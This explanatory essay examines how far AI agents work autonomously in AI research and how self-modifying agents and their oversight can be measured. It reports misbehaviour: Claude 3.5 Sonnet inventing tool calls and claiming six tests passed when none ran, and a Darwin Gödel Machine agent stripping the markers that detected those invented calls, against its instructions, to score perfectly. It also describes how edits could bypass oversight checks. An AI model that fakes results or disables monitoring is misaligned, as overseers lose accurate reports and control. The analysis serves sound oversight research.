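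Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers. Acceptance is weak evidence of research ability, because reviewers disagree so much. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit several papers and publicise only the best result. If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, three submissions will produce at least one success 49% of the time. One system, AI Scientist-v2, wrote three papers for a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The system's developers reported all three results, which makes the success much easier to interpret.

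### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

AI companies can see far more of their agents' research than outsiders can. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI collaborates, meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without people.

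Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August. None of the August work was at AL5, but more than 90% was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated under closer direction on at least 64%.

People could therefore choose every task that Claude "leads". Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run is unstable, reads its progress reports and approves the fix. Claude has led that task, even though the researcher decided it was worth doing and judged whether the answer was right.

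The method is also indirect, because Anthropic had its own models make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. If a researcher corrects an agent's plan after a conversation over lunch, the records may not show it, and the rating will then give Claude too much credit. Models may also rate work by similar models too highly. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

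A constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than the rise, so the rise is better evidence. But even a real rise doesn't necessarily mean that Claude took over work that people used to lead. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks and AI leads one of them. Agents then become so cheap to use that researchers add 34 small tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and AI leads them all. If each task counts equally, AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, while people still lead 99.

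Outsiders can't easily settle questions about automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. METR, which evaluates AI systems, drew on extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

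### Writing code and leading research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. May 2026 falls between the dates of the index's readings of under 1% and 26%, so Claude was probably leading a quarter of the research or less while it was writing most of the code.

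The two figures are consistent because they measure different things. If an engineer specifies a change function by function and Claude types it out, the code counts as Claude's, although the engineer did most of the thinking. Choosing which of ten experiments to run may take no code.

The share of code written by AI also leaves out the work of checking it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. People's work has partly moved from writing code to reading it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, among other measures. This would help show whether people are doing less of the work or a different part of it.

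### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This fits the results of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents did the engineering but struggled to decide what evidence would answer an open question. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

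By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, so agents accounted for about 76% of the hours worked. This figure has much the same weakness as the share of code, because an agent that spends a night on a dead end adds as many hours as one that solves the problem. OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. This is limited evidence that people make the plans, because a planning decision can be as short as "drop this approach".

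Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some of those tasks might have succeeded without it, since a researcher may step in to correct a serious mistake or just to ask for a different chart. But OpenAI says that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

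Suppose agents attempt 100 such tasks and succeed at 60, and people intervene in 33 of the successes. The agents completed the other 27 without intervention. Alone, they could have completed anywhere from 27 tasks, if every intervention was necessary, to 60, if none was. The company could narrow this range by randomly choosing some tasks on which nobody may intervene.

These figures also depend on an AI classifier's judgment of whether each task succeeded, and they exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. The researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and presumably chose many that they expected agents to manage. Even when nobody intervened during a task, a person had first defined it well enough for an agent to do.

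### Instructions built into the scaffold

A high-level prompt may be short because the agent's scaffold already contains detailed instructions. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of those instructions to see what difference they made.

The agents chose training data for a model that answers questions about images. Each agent could select 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000. A fixed program trained the model on the selection and returned the model's average score on eight benchmarks. The agent then revised its selection rule and tried again, usually for ten attempts. It couldn't change the model, the training procedure or the tests.

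The agents did well with only an open prompt that stated the task, the limits and the commands. The model scored 28.8 without training on the data pool and 37.1 when trained on all of it. Random selections of 10,000 examples averaged 31.9, and the better of two published methods scored 33.3. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, reached 33.7, achieving 59% of the gain from the full pool with 1.5% of the data.

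Claude Code's lead of 0.4 over the published method may be partly luck. The main measure of a session is its best attempt, and the best of ten random selections scored 32.5, which beat their average by a larger margin, 0.6.

In one recorded session, the agent tried a new kind of selection rule in only two of its ten attempts. In most of the others, it changed how many examples came from each source. Its last two improvements raised the score from 33.63 to 33.70 and then to 33.74. Scores from random selections varied by about 0.3, so the agent was probably tuning its rule to noise by then.

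Kang and colleagues then tried scaffolds with more guidance.

| Scaffold | What people supplied | How the agents searched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open prompt | The task, the limits and the commands | Mostly small changes to one kind of rule |
| Light | Optional lists of strategies or summaries of research papers | Much the same |
| Heavy | A requirement to cite, implement and adapt a published method in every attempt | More exploration of new kinds of rule |

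Under the strongest scaffold, an agent devised a rule that favoured examples on which the model made large errors, but filtered out those that were probably just noisy. The rule beat the published methods with a tenth as much data.

The agents could apply the research literature, but they did so reliably only when required to. Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for 48 hours, and the agents acknowledged the instruction early on but later ignored it. A stricter scaffold might have helped there too, but the agents choosing data got a score after every attempt, and no program can score an open research question that way.

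Kang and colleagues say that their agent composed the winning rule "autonomously" and without human design input. This describes the rule fairly, since nobody told the agent which methods to combine. But people had decided that the agent should keep trying new kinds of method, a decision that the other agents kept getting wrong. Someone using the same model with an open prompt should not expect the same result.

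It would help if developers reported results at several levels of human guidance, from an open instruction to a scripted pipeline in which people fix every step and the model only fills in the details. An agent that succeeds with the open instruction has shown that it can plan the work, while one that succeeds only in the pipeline may still be very useful but relies on people for the plan.

### The dispute over an enzyme system

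A dispute in biology also centers on how much direction people gave the AI. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Nobody yet knows what the system does, but it includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Beside the enzyme's gene is a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, similar to those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and an additional protein as part of a larger system. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, the article adds, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it was new.

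*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases that nobody had characterised. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed repeats, counted them, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Human scientists then did all the laboratory work, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*.

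The search seems to fit AL4 on the scale Anthropic uses for its own research. Claude did most of the task from a high-level prompt, but people chose the problem and checked the answer, so the search falls short of AL5.

#### Four years of earlier work

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is listed as a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group found the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but had not published them.

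For the last three of those years, Mestre and his colleagues had also used Claude in their research, and he had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the systems. He worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

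Mestre's claim to have been first is well supported. The New York Times reviewed his messages, figures and other records, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said he had been discussing the systems with Mestre's group for years. But Claude could still have found the systems independently, because Mestre's work was unpublished and Claude may not have seen it.

The evidence that Mestre's drafts reached the model is much weaker. He points out that the systems are rare, that the repeats are hard to tell from random sequences, and that Claude analysed the same 2022 experiment his group had used. But its data were available to others, and anyone studying RNA from these viruses might have used them. Mestre acknowledged that the similarities could be a coincidence. In October, he told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work (CNN's report appears in Scripps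 News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

He now thinks it more plausible that people gave the search much more direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. They could therefore have guided the agents closely, though their expertise doesn't show that they did. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, because Claude had received a broad direction and then used its own judgment about what was interesting, which he called "a real shift".

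Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases to start from. This could matter a lot, because the more closely the examples were related to the enzyme that Claude singled out, the more people had already narrowed the search. The New York Times reported that the scientists had not described their precise prompts.

Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the prompts, the five examples, the agents' logs and the number of earlier searches that found nothing. Someone could also test whether Mestre's drafts were necessary by running the same search with another company's model that had never had access to them. If that model also picked out the repeats, the drafts would not be needed to explain Claude's success. A failure would be inconclusive, because the model might just be worse at the task.

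## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

Kang and colleagues got their agents to search more widely by changing the scaffold. A coding agent can also change its own scaffold, since a scaffold is mostly code. It then has to judge whether the altered version would work better. This is harder than judging whether it can do a given task, partly because the edit can change the ability the agent is assessing.

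An agent could prove beforehand that a change to its own code will help, or it could make the change and test the result. Theorists started with the first approach.

### Rewriting only after a proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite will raise its expected utility (the average value of the outcomes it might reach). The machine follows some ordinary strategy while it searches for a proof, and replaces its old code when it finds one (*Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, 2014). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, calls this design the theoretical ceiling of self-improvement.

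A Gödel machine changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, so it never has to guess at its own abilities. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that such an agent must start from assumed probabilities about its environment, which makes its proofs about the environment no more reliable than statistical estimates.

### Why an agent can't prove that its own reasoning is sound

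An agent faces a further problem when it wants to approve a successor that will make its own decisions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) stresses that the agent can't be expected to predict those decisions. If it could work them all out now, it would gain little from a smarter successor. It therefore needs a general reason to trust the successor.

The obvious reason for an agent to approve its successor is that both reason in the same way. Suppose both take only actions that they can prove safe, using the same rules of proof. The agent could then approve the successor if it could prove, for every action, "if this action is provably safe, then it is safe". Löb's theorem rules out such a proof, although most people would accept the statement immediately.

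The theorem concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system proves "if P is provable in this system, then P", it also proves P. The argument uses a self-referring sentence L, which stands for "if L is provable in this system, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of P.
2. The system can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
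3. By assumption, it also proves "if P is provable, then P". Together these give "if L is provable, then P".
4. That sentence is L, so the system has proved L. By step 1, it can prove P.

Now let P be "wiping the disk is safe". An agent that proved the general principle would also prove that wiping the disk, or any other action, is safe, so its proofs would be worthless. A consistent agent can prove the principle only for actions it can already prove safe, which doesn't help with decisions it hasn't foreseen. It can trust a successor that uses weaker rules of proof, but then each generation could prove less than the last.

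In the original work on self-trust in self-modifying agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle. They considered a chain of agents, each of which must prove that building the next one will achieve a goal. The obstacle arises even if the successor is no smarter. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that an agent can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it uses before modifying itself.

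### Partial ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed endless chains of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and the agents' ability to prove things never falls below a set level. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* offers a more restrictive solution, in which the second agent is allowed to think but not act. For a program that edits itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it can rewrite.

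Other researchers have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves in this way, and proposes two that avoid the obstacle. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents work by Fallenstein and Soares on the broader problem of how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions.

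Another option is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues build on this by studying updateless decision theory, under which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses a single plan that covers every situation. If rewards depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks, every plan that includes self-modification can be replaced by an equally good one without it. The agent therefore has no reason to change itself.

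Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one decision never has to trust a later one. In a second version, the agent chooses each action separately, which can lead to a worse outcome. For example, an agent might press a button twice and earn $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red now. The second proof therefore assumes that such problems don't arise, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

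These results concern whether an agent would want to keep its present way of making decisions. That question matters a great deal for safety, because an agent that rewrites its own code could remove its safeguards, but the results don't help predict whether a new file editor would make the agent better at fixing bugs.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes a more practical role for proof. Each self-modification would come with a proof, so that people could still establish properties of a system that changes while it runs. Proving that an edit leaves a spending limit in place, for example, should be much easier than proving that it makes the agent more capable.

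### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead of proof to judge changes to an AI system. They argue that in practice nobody can prove whether most such changes will help. For instance, a new testing tool that sounds useful may confuse a particular model or suit only some tasks.

Their system begins with one simple coding agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent can run commands and use an editor that views or overwrites whole files. The system then repeats four steps:

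1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1, a separate reasoning model, reads the record of the parent's performance and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones, because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. An agent with success rate s and c working children gets the selection weight

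sigmoid(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The chance of selection is this weight divided by the total for all eligible agents. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent.

Full tests are expensive, so the system tests in stages. Every new agent first attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two then attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

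After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. The system had changed its editing tool so that it could view selected lines and replace specific pieces of text. It had also added a way to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several programming languages, and tried removing parts of the system.

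| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Some of the improvements carried over to other benchmarks and models, though how much a scaffold helps can depend heavily on the model it uses. The agent that developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent, although it had never trained on those exercises. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 19.0%. But when the researchers put Claude models into the agent that had developed on Polyglot with o3-mini, it gained only a little over one point on Polyglot.

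### What people supplied

Nobody told the agent to write a better file editor, and nobody approved individual changes during the run. People had nonetheless settled a lot beforehand. They supplied:

- the first agent and the language models, which the system could not retrain
- the benchmark, which defined what counted as an improvement
- the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents in the archive
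- the diagnosis prompt, which described how the code was organised
- the thresholds for moving to the next stage of testing
- the sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits that kept the agents away from the host computer

The agents could not edit the selection rules. Zhang and colleagues explain that letting the system search for better rules could take far more computing power.

The use of a separate diagnosis model is the detail most relevant to self-assessment, because it means the agent being edited did not choose which of its weaknesses to work on. Zhang and colleagues used o1 for the diagnosis because it reasoned better than the other models available. They see no fundamental barrier to an agent diagnosing itself, which may be true, but they did not test it in these runs.

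### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to prevent a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers ran the system for 150 iterations and used three tasks to score new agents from 0 to 2 on how well they prevented this fault.

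To catch invented tool calls, the researchers had the scaffold add markers to its record whenever it really ran a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. One agent, whose line of development included attempts to strip invented results from the output, scored 1.67 without cheating. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two edits, but it had removed the markers from the record, against its instructions. This stopped the check from detecting invented tool calls, which were still a problem.

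This is objective hacking, which means raising a score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents during editing, because hacking was more frequent when agents could see them. That didn't prevent the hacking here, because the functions relied on markers produced by code that the agent could still edit.

The agent may not have intended to cheat. A comment in its new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format, and that may have been its only purpose. The system selected agents by their scores, so it would have favoured the edit either way.

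### Whether a failure led to the right repair

If the diagnosis step works as intended, seeing a particular failure should help the system fix it. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) tested this with the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and its stripped-down versions. When the system based an edit on a failed task, it drew that task at random from the parent's failures, so the paper could compare how often an edit repaired the chosen task with how often it repaired the others.

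Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the task that had prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected if the choice of task had made no difference. The repair rate was 8.3% for the chosen tasks and 11.6% for other tasks the parent agent had failed, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −8.2 to +2.0 points. The sample was large enough to give the test an 89% chance of detecting an 8-point advantage for the chosen tasks.

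The diagnoses may still have been useful. The prompt told o1 to propose general improvements, and an edit that helps equally with every failure will show no special effect on the one that led to it. For example, three different failures early in the SWE-bench run led o1 to propose letting the editor change a range of lines. That was a good idea, but almost any failure could have prompted it.

The average edit didn't help much either. In the main SWE-bench run, a new agent scored 1.1 points higher than its parent on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. A typical edit repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. Some edits were based on a general goal written by the designers, such as avoiding empty patches, instead of a failed task. Across the three SWE-bench runs, these edits raised the score by 0.34 points on average, and the others by 0.33.

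Rong He then simulated the system with edits that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt but had no benefit on average, so any progress had to come from the selection rules. The best agent in a typical simulation reached 51%, almost the same as the 50% in the real run. The system could therefore have made all its progress by producing varied edits and keeping the lucky ones. However, the simulation used figures from the same runs, so it shows only that this explanation is sufficient.

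It also weakens the evidence that self-improvement compounds. When the first agent made every edit, the simulated best scores mostly fell between 31% and 59%, compared with 37% to 65% for the full system. These ranges overlap so much that the 11-point gap between the two real SWE-bench runs could be luck.

Self-editing had one clear advantage. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the first agent did all the editing. The rate rose during the self-editing run and fell during the other. Self-editing agents broke their own code less often, but Rong He found no sign that better agents made more valuable edits.

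#### Repairing one failure and causing others

Models can respond to a specific failure when they see it directly. In a controlled experiment, Rong He had Qwen3-4B, a small language model, revise the instructions it followed when answering questions. After seeing one question it had failed and the correct answer, it wrote instructions that led it to answer that question correctly 52% of the time and the other questions it had failed 27% of the time.

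Its overall score nevertheless fell by 19 points, because the revisions broke 31% of the answers that had been right. Many revisions dropped or rewrote a line that kept answers short and in the format the scoring program required, so some answers ran out of space or were in the wrong format. But the revisions raised the score by 5.4 points when the starting instructions contained deliberately bad rules that caused many failures at once.

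An agent may therefore understand and fix a failure but still be wrong that it has improved overall. To predict that accurately, it would also have to foresee what the edit will break.

### Predicting the value of an edit before running it

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, judges a potential parent partly by how its descendants perform. If the agent and its descendants have n successes and m failures between them, the average estimate of their success rate is

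(1 + n)/(2 + n + m).

With 6 successes and 2 failures, this gives 0.7. A new agent with no results starts at 0.5, whether the edit that created it was good or bad.

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tried to predict the value of an edit from its text. They first tested 96 edits and fitted a simple formula to the results, using the parent's success rate and eight numbers that summarised the text of the change. The system then scored eight proposals at a time with this formula and ran only the most promising one.

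The formula ranked edits only slightly better than chance. Its rank correlation with the measured results was 0.18 to 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. Noise in the measured results may partly explain the low correlation, since each edit was tested on only 16 tasks, four times per task.

The clearest evidence that the text itself helps comes from the first step of each search, when all eight proposals had the same parent. The formula's choice scored on average about 2 to 3 points higher than the first proposal in all four settings. These are the results for the agents each method returned at the end, on tasks kept out of the search.

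| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting scaffold | 82.3% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 22.0% |
| Parent's success rate only | 85.3% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 23.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
| Prediction from the edit | 86.6% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 28.4% |

(HumanEval+ is a set of short Python problems.)

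Prediction ranked first each time, but its lead over Huxley-Gödel selection was small. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the lead was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 4.7. Testing the 96 practice edits also used roughly 70% of each search's evaluations, although all the methods had the same total budget.

These predictions came from a formula fitted from outside the agents, so they aren't evidence that the agents knew which of their edits would help. Neither Darzi and colleagues nor Rong He asked an agent to state the chance that its edit would raise the score. That question would be easy to add to such a search, and the answers could be scored by AUROC like any other confidence stated in advance.

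### How many tasks a comparison needs

Even a test can't easily show whether a single edit helped. Suppose two agents each attempt 60 separate tasks and each has about a 50% chance of solving any one of them. The standard error of the difference between their success rates is

√(0.5 × 0.5/60 + 0.5 × 0.5/60) ≈ 0.091,

or about 9 points. A 5-point improvement is barely half that size, so it would be lost in the noise.

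For a 5-point gain to equal two standard errors, the standard error has to be 2.5 points. The number of tasks for each agent is then

2 × 0.5 × 0.5/0.025² = 800.

SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. Even with 800 tasks per agent, an agent that was truly 5 points better would show a gain of two standard errors only about half the time, because two standard errors would be about 5 points and the measured gain would fall below that as often as above it. Showing such a gain four times in five would take about 1,600 tasks per agent.

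Giving both agents the same tasks helps, because tasks that both solve or both fail add no noise to the difference. If an edit repairs r of n tasks and breaks b of them, the standard error is approximately

√(r + b − (r − b)²/n)/n.

The typical edit in Rong He's analysis repaired 7 of 58 tasks and broke 6, a gain of 1.7 points with a standard error of 6.2 points. The test therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the edit helped. If edits keep changing the same share of results, a 5-point gain would equal two standard errors with about 355 shared tasks.

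The Darwin Gödel Machine's overall gain of 30 points is far too large to be noise of this kind. If the first and last agents had each attempted a separate set of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points. A search can make real progress overall even if nobody can tell which steps were improvements.

However, choosing the best of many agents inflates the final score. If 40 identical agents with a true success rate of 50% each attempted a different set of 60 tasks, the best of them would score about 64% on average. The inflation should be smaller when all the agents attempt the same tasks, as they did here, but it doesn't disappear. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 38.0% of the tasks used in the search and 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both.

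### The 2026 successors

The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the highest scores in Darzi and colleagues' overview, with a reported 78.3% on a 60-task version of SWE-bench Verified and 93.3% on Polyglot. The Huxley-Gödel Machine has a reported score of 56.7% on the same 60-task version. The two systems used different language models, so the gap doesn't show that one is better at improving itself. A fair comparison would run both with the same model and measure how much each improved on its starting score.

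Some successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine can edit more of the process that improves them. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), HyperAgents can change the mechanisms that produce its improvements, which the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. In Zhou's own system, a model rewrites the scaffold it uses for a task and can also rewrite its strategy for making those changes. The outermost layer, which controls changes to that strategy, stays fixed, and the agent can't change the scoring or how tasks are divided into practice and test sets.

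Zhou tried this on text-based games with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview. Progress rose by 39 points in BabyAI, 33 in Crafter, 25 in TextWorld and 15 in MiniHack. On two easier sets of puzzles, the best scaffolds scored 0.98 and 1.00 out of 1 on puzzles the search had not used. The model's reasoning was switched on when it rewrote its scaffold but off when it played. This helps isolate the scaffold's effect, but the gains might be smaller if the model also reasoned while playing, as users would normally let it do.

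Zhou also has the model write down a hypothesis before each round of changes, including the improvement it expects and the result that would disprove the hypothesis. Comparing these hypotheses with the actual results would be a good way to test whether a model can predict the effects of its own edits.

A cheaper alternative to all these systems is to let the original agent try each task several times. Zhou cites a 2026 evaluation by Wang and colleagues in which automatically improved scaffolds could fail to beat simple methods of this kind, and often overfitted to their practice tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent makes several attempts per task, while its first agent made only one, so some of the rise from 20% to 50% may come from the extra attempts.

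A better scaffold can't make up for everything the model lacks. In NetHack, the hardest of Zhou's games, rewriting the scaffold brought no improvement. Zhou attributes this to the limits of the model and to scores that gave too little information about which changes to keep.

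## What overseers can check

Test results for a self-modifying agent soon go out of date, because the agent may have changed its tools, its prompts or the code that makes it stop and ask since it took the test. Agents judge their chances of success badly even on ordinary coding tasks, so overseers can't rely on an agent to tell them whether a change was safe and need evidence they can collect independently.

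### Certificates that lapse when the agent changes

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue each agent an autonomy certificate, which sets the highest of their five levels at which the agent may operate. The body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. The developer gives the body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at, say, level 3 and no higher. The body then runs its own private tests and grants the certificate if the results agree with the developer's evidence.

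The certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and setting. If any of these changes, the developer has to apply again. For example, a new tool that edits a database creates new situations where the agent should ask for approval. Feng and colleagues would allow a quicker renewal for minor updates.

This would work for a product that changes a few times a year, but the Darwin Gödel Machine went through 80 rounds of self-editing in about two weeks, or about one every four hours. Quick renewals wouldn't help much, because a small edit can matter a great deal. One agent in that project needed only two edits to remove the markers that researchers used to detect invented tool calls.

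Retesting every version also takes many tests when the failures that matter are rare. If an agent fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 300 passes with no failures rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 400, roughly how often GPT-5.6 Sol did something seriously objectionable in OpenAI employees' coding tasks, takes about 1,200 passes with no failures, or 96,000 for 80 versions. Measuring small changes in ability also takes hundreds of tasks per version.

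If the same test also decides which edits survive, the search will tend to keep edits that exploit the test's flaws. A more workable arrangement would be to let the agent edit itself in a closed environment, freeze the version that people will use, and certify that version with tests the search never used. The certificate would lapse as soon as anyone switched self-editing back on.

Hidden help could also make a certificate inaccurate. Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation counts only the user's help, but someone working for the developer could also be helping, as the SEC alleges happened when Nate demonstrated its shopping app. The certifying body should therefore run the agent on its own computers and give the developer's staff no access to them.

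### Reading the code

An overseer can learn something about an agent's autonomy by reading its code, without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, inspected ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. One AutoGen setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only to decide when to stop, or never. Three researchers checked the code for this setting and four other features, and agreed on a score for each.

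| Feature | Low autonomy | Middle | High autonomy | Agreement between raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions the agent can take | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Limits on its environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Limits on how agents interact | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human input | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| What people can observe | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

(The first three columns of figures count applications. Agreement is Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.)

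Seven of the ten applications counted as never consulting a person. But a single score can hide what the parts of an application do. Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one subagent that consults a person and others that don't, but the raters put Dream Team at the high end for human input and GraphRAG at the low end.

An agent set to always ask for input may still carry on after a delay if its developer has supplied an automatic reply. Overseers also can't tell from the code whether the person who clicks "approve" understands the request, or whether the vendor has a bookkeeper correcting the results overnight.

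A big advantage of code inspection for self-modifying agents is that it takes little enough effort to repeat after every edit. A program could compare each version with the last and hold back any edit that changes the human-input setting, the logging or the network access. The agent might get the same effect by changing something else, so an edit that passes this check could still be harmful. Outsiders can inspect the code of open-source agents freely, but they need the developer's permission for most commercial products.

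### Recording the help people give

To check a claim of autonomy, an overseer needs a record of human interventions. A useful record would give the time of each intervention, who made it, what they changed and whether the agent had asked for help. The last item shows whether the agent recognised its limits or someone had to step in without being asked.

Kirgis and colleagues give a simple example by publishing a list of interventions with their research experiment. With a similar record, the Meta employees testing Muse could have seen which calls a contractor had made.

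The vendor usually has to keep this log, and it has commercial reasons to leave things out. A large customer or an auditor could ask to compare the log with the vendor's other records, such as contractors' pay and logins. If the call-centre bill rises in proportion to the number of orders, the software probably isn't completing them alone. Help that nobody thinks to write down, such as restarting a stalled agent, will be missing from the log unless the scaffold records it automatically.

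### Why a person in the loop may not be enough

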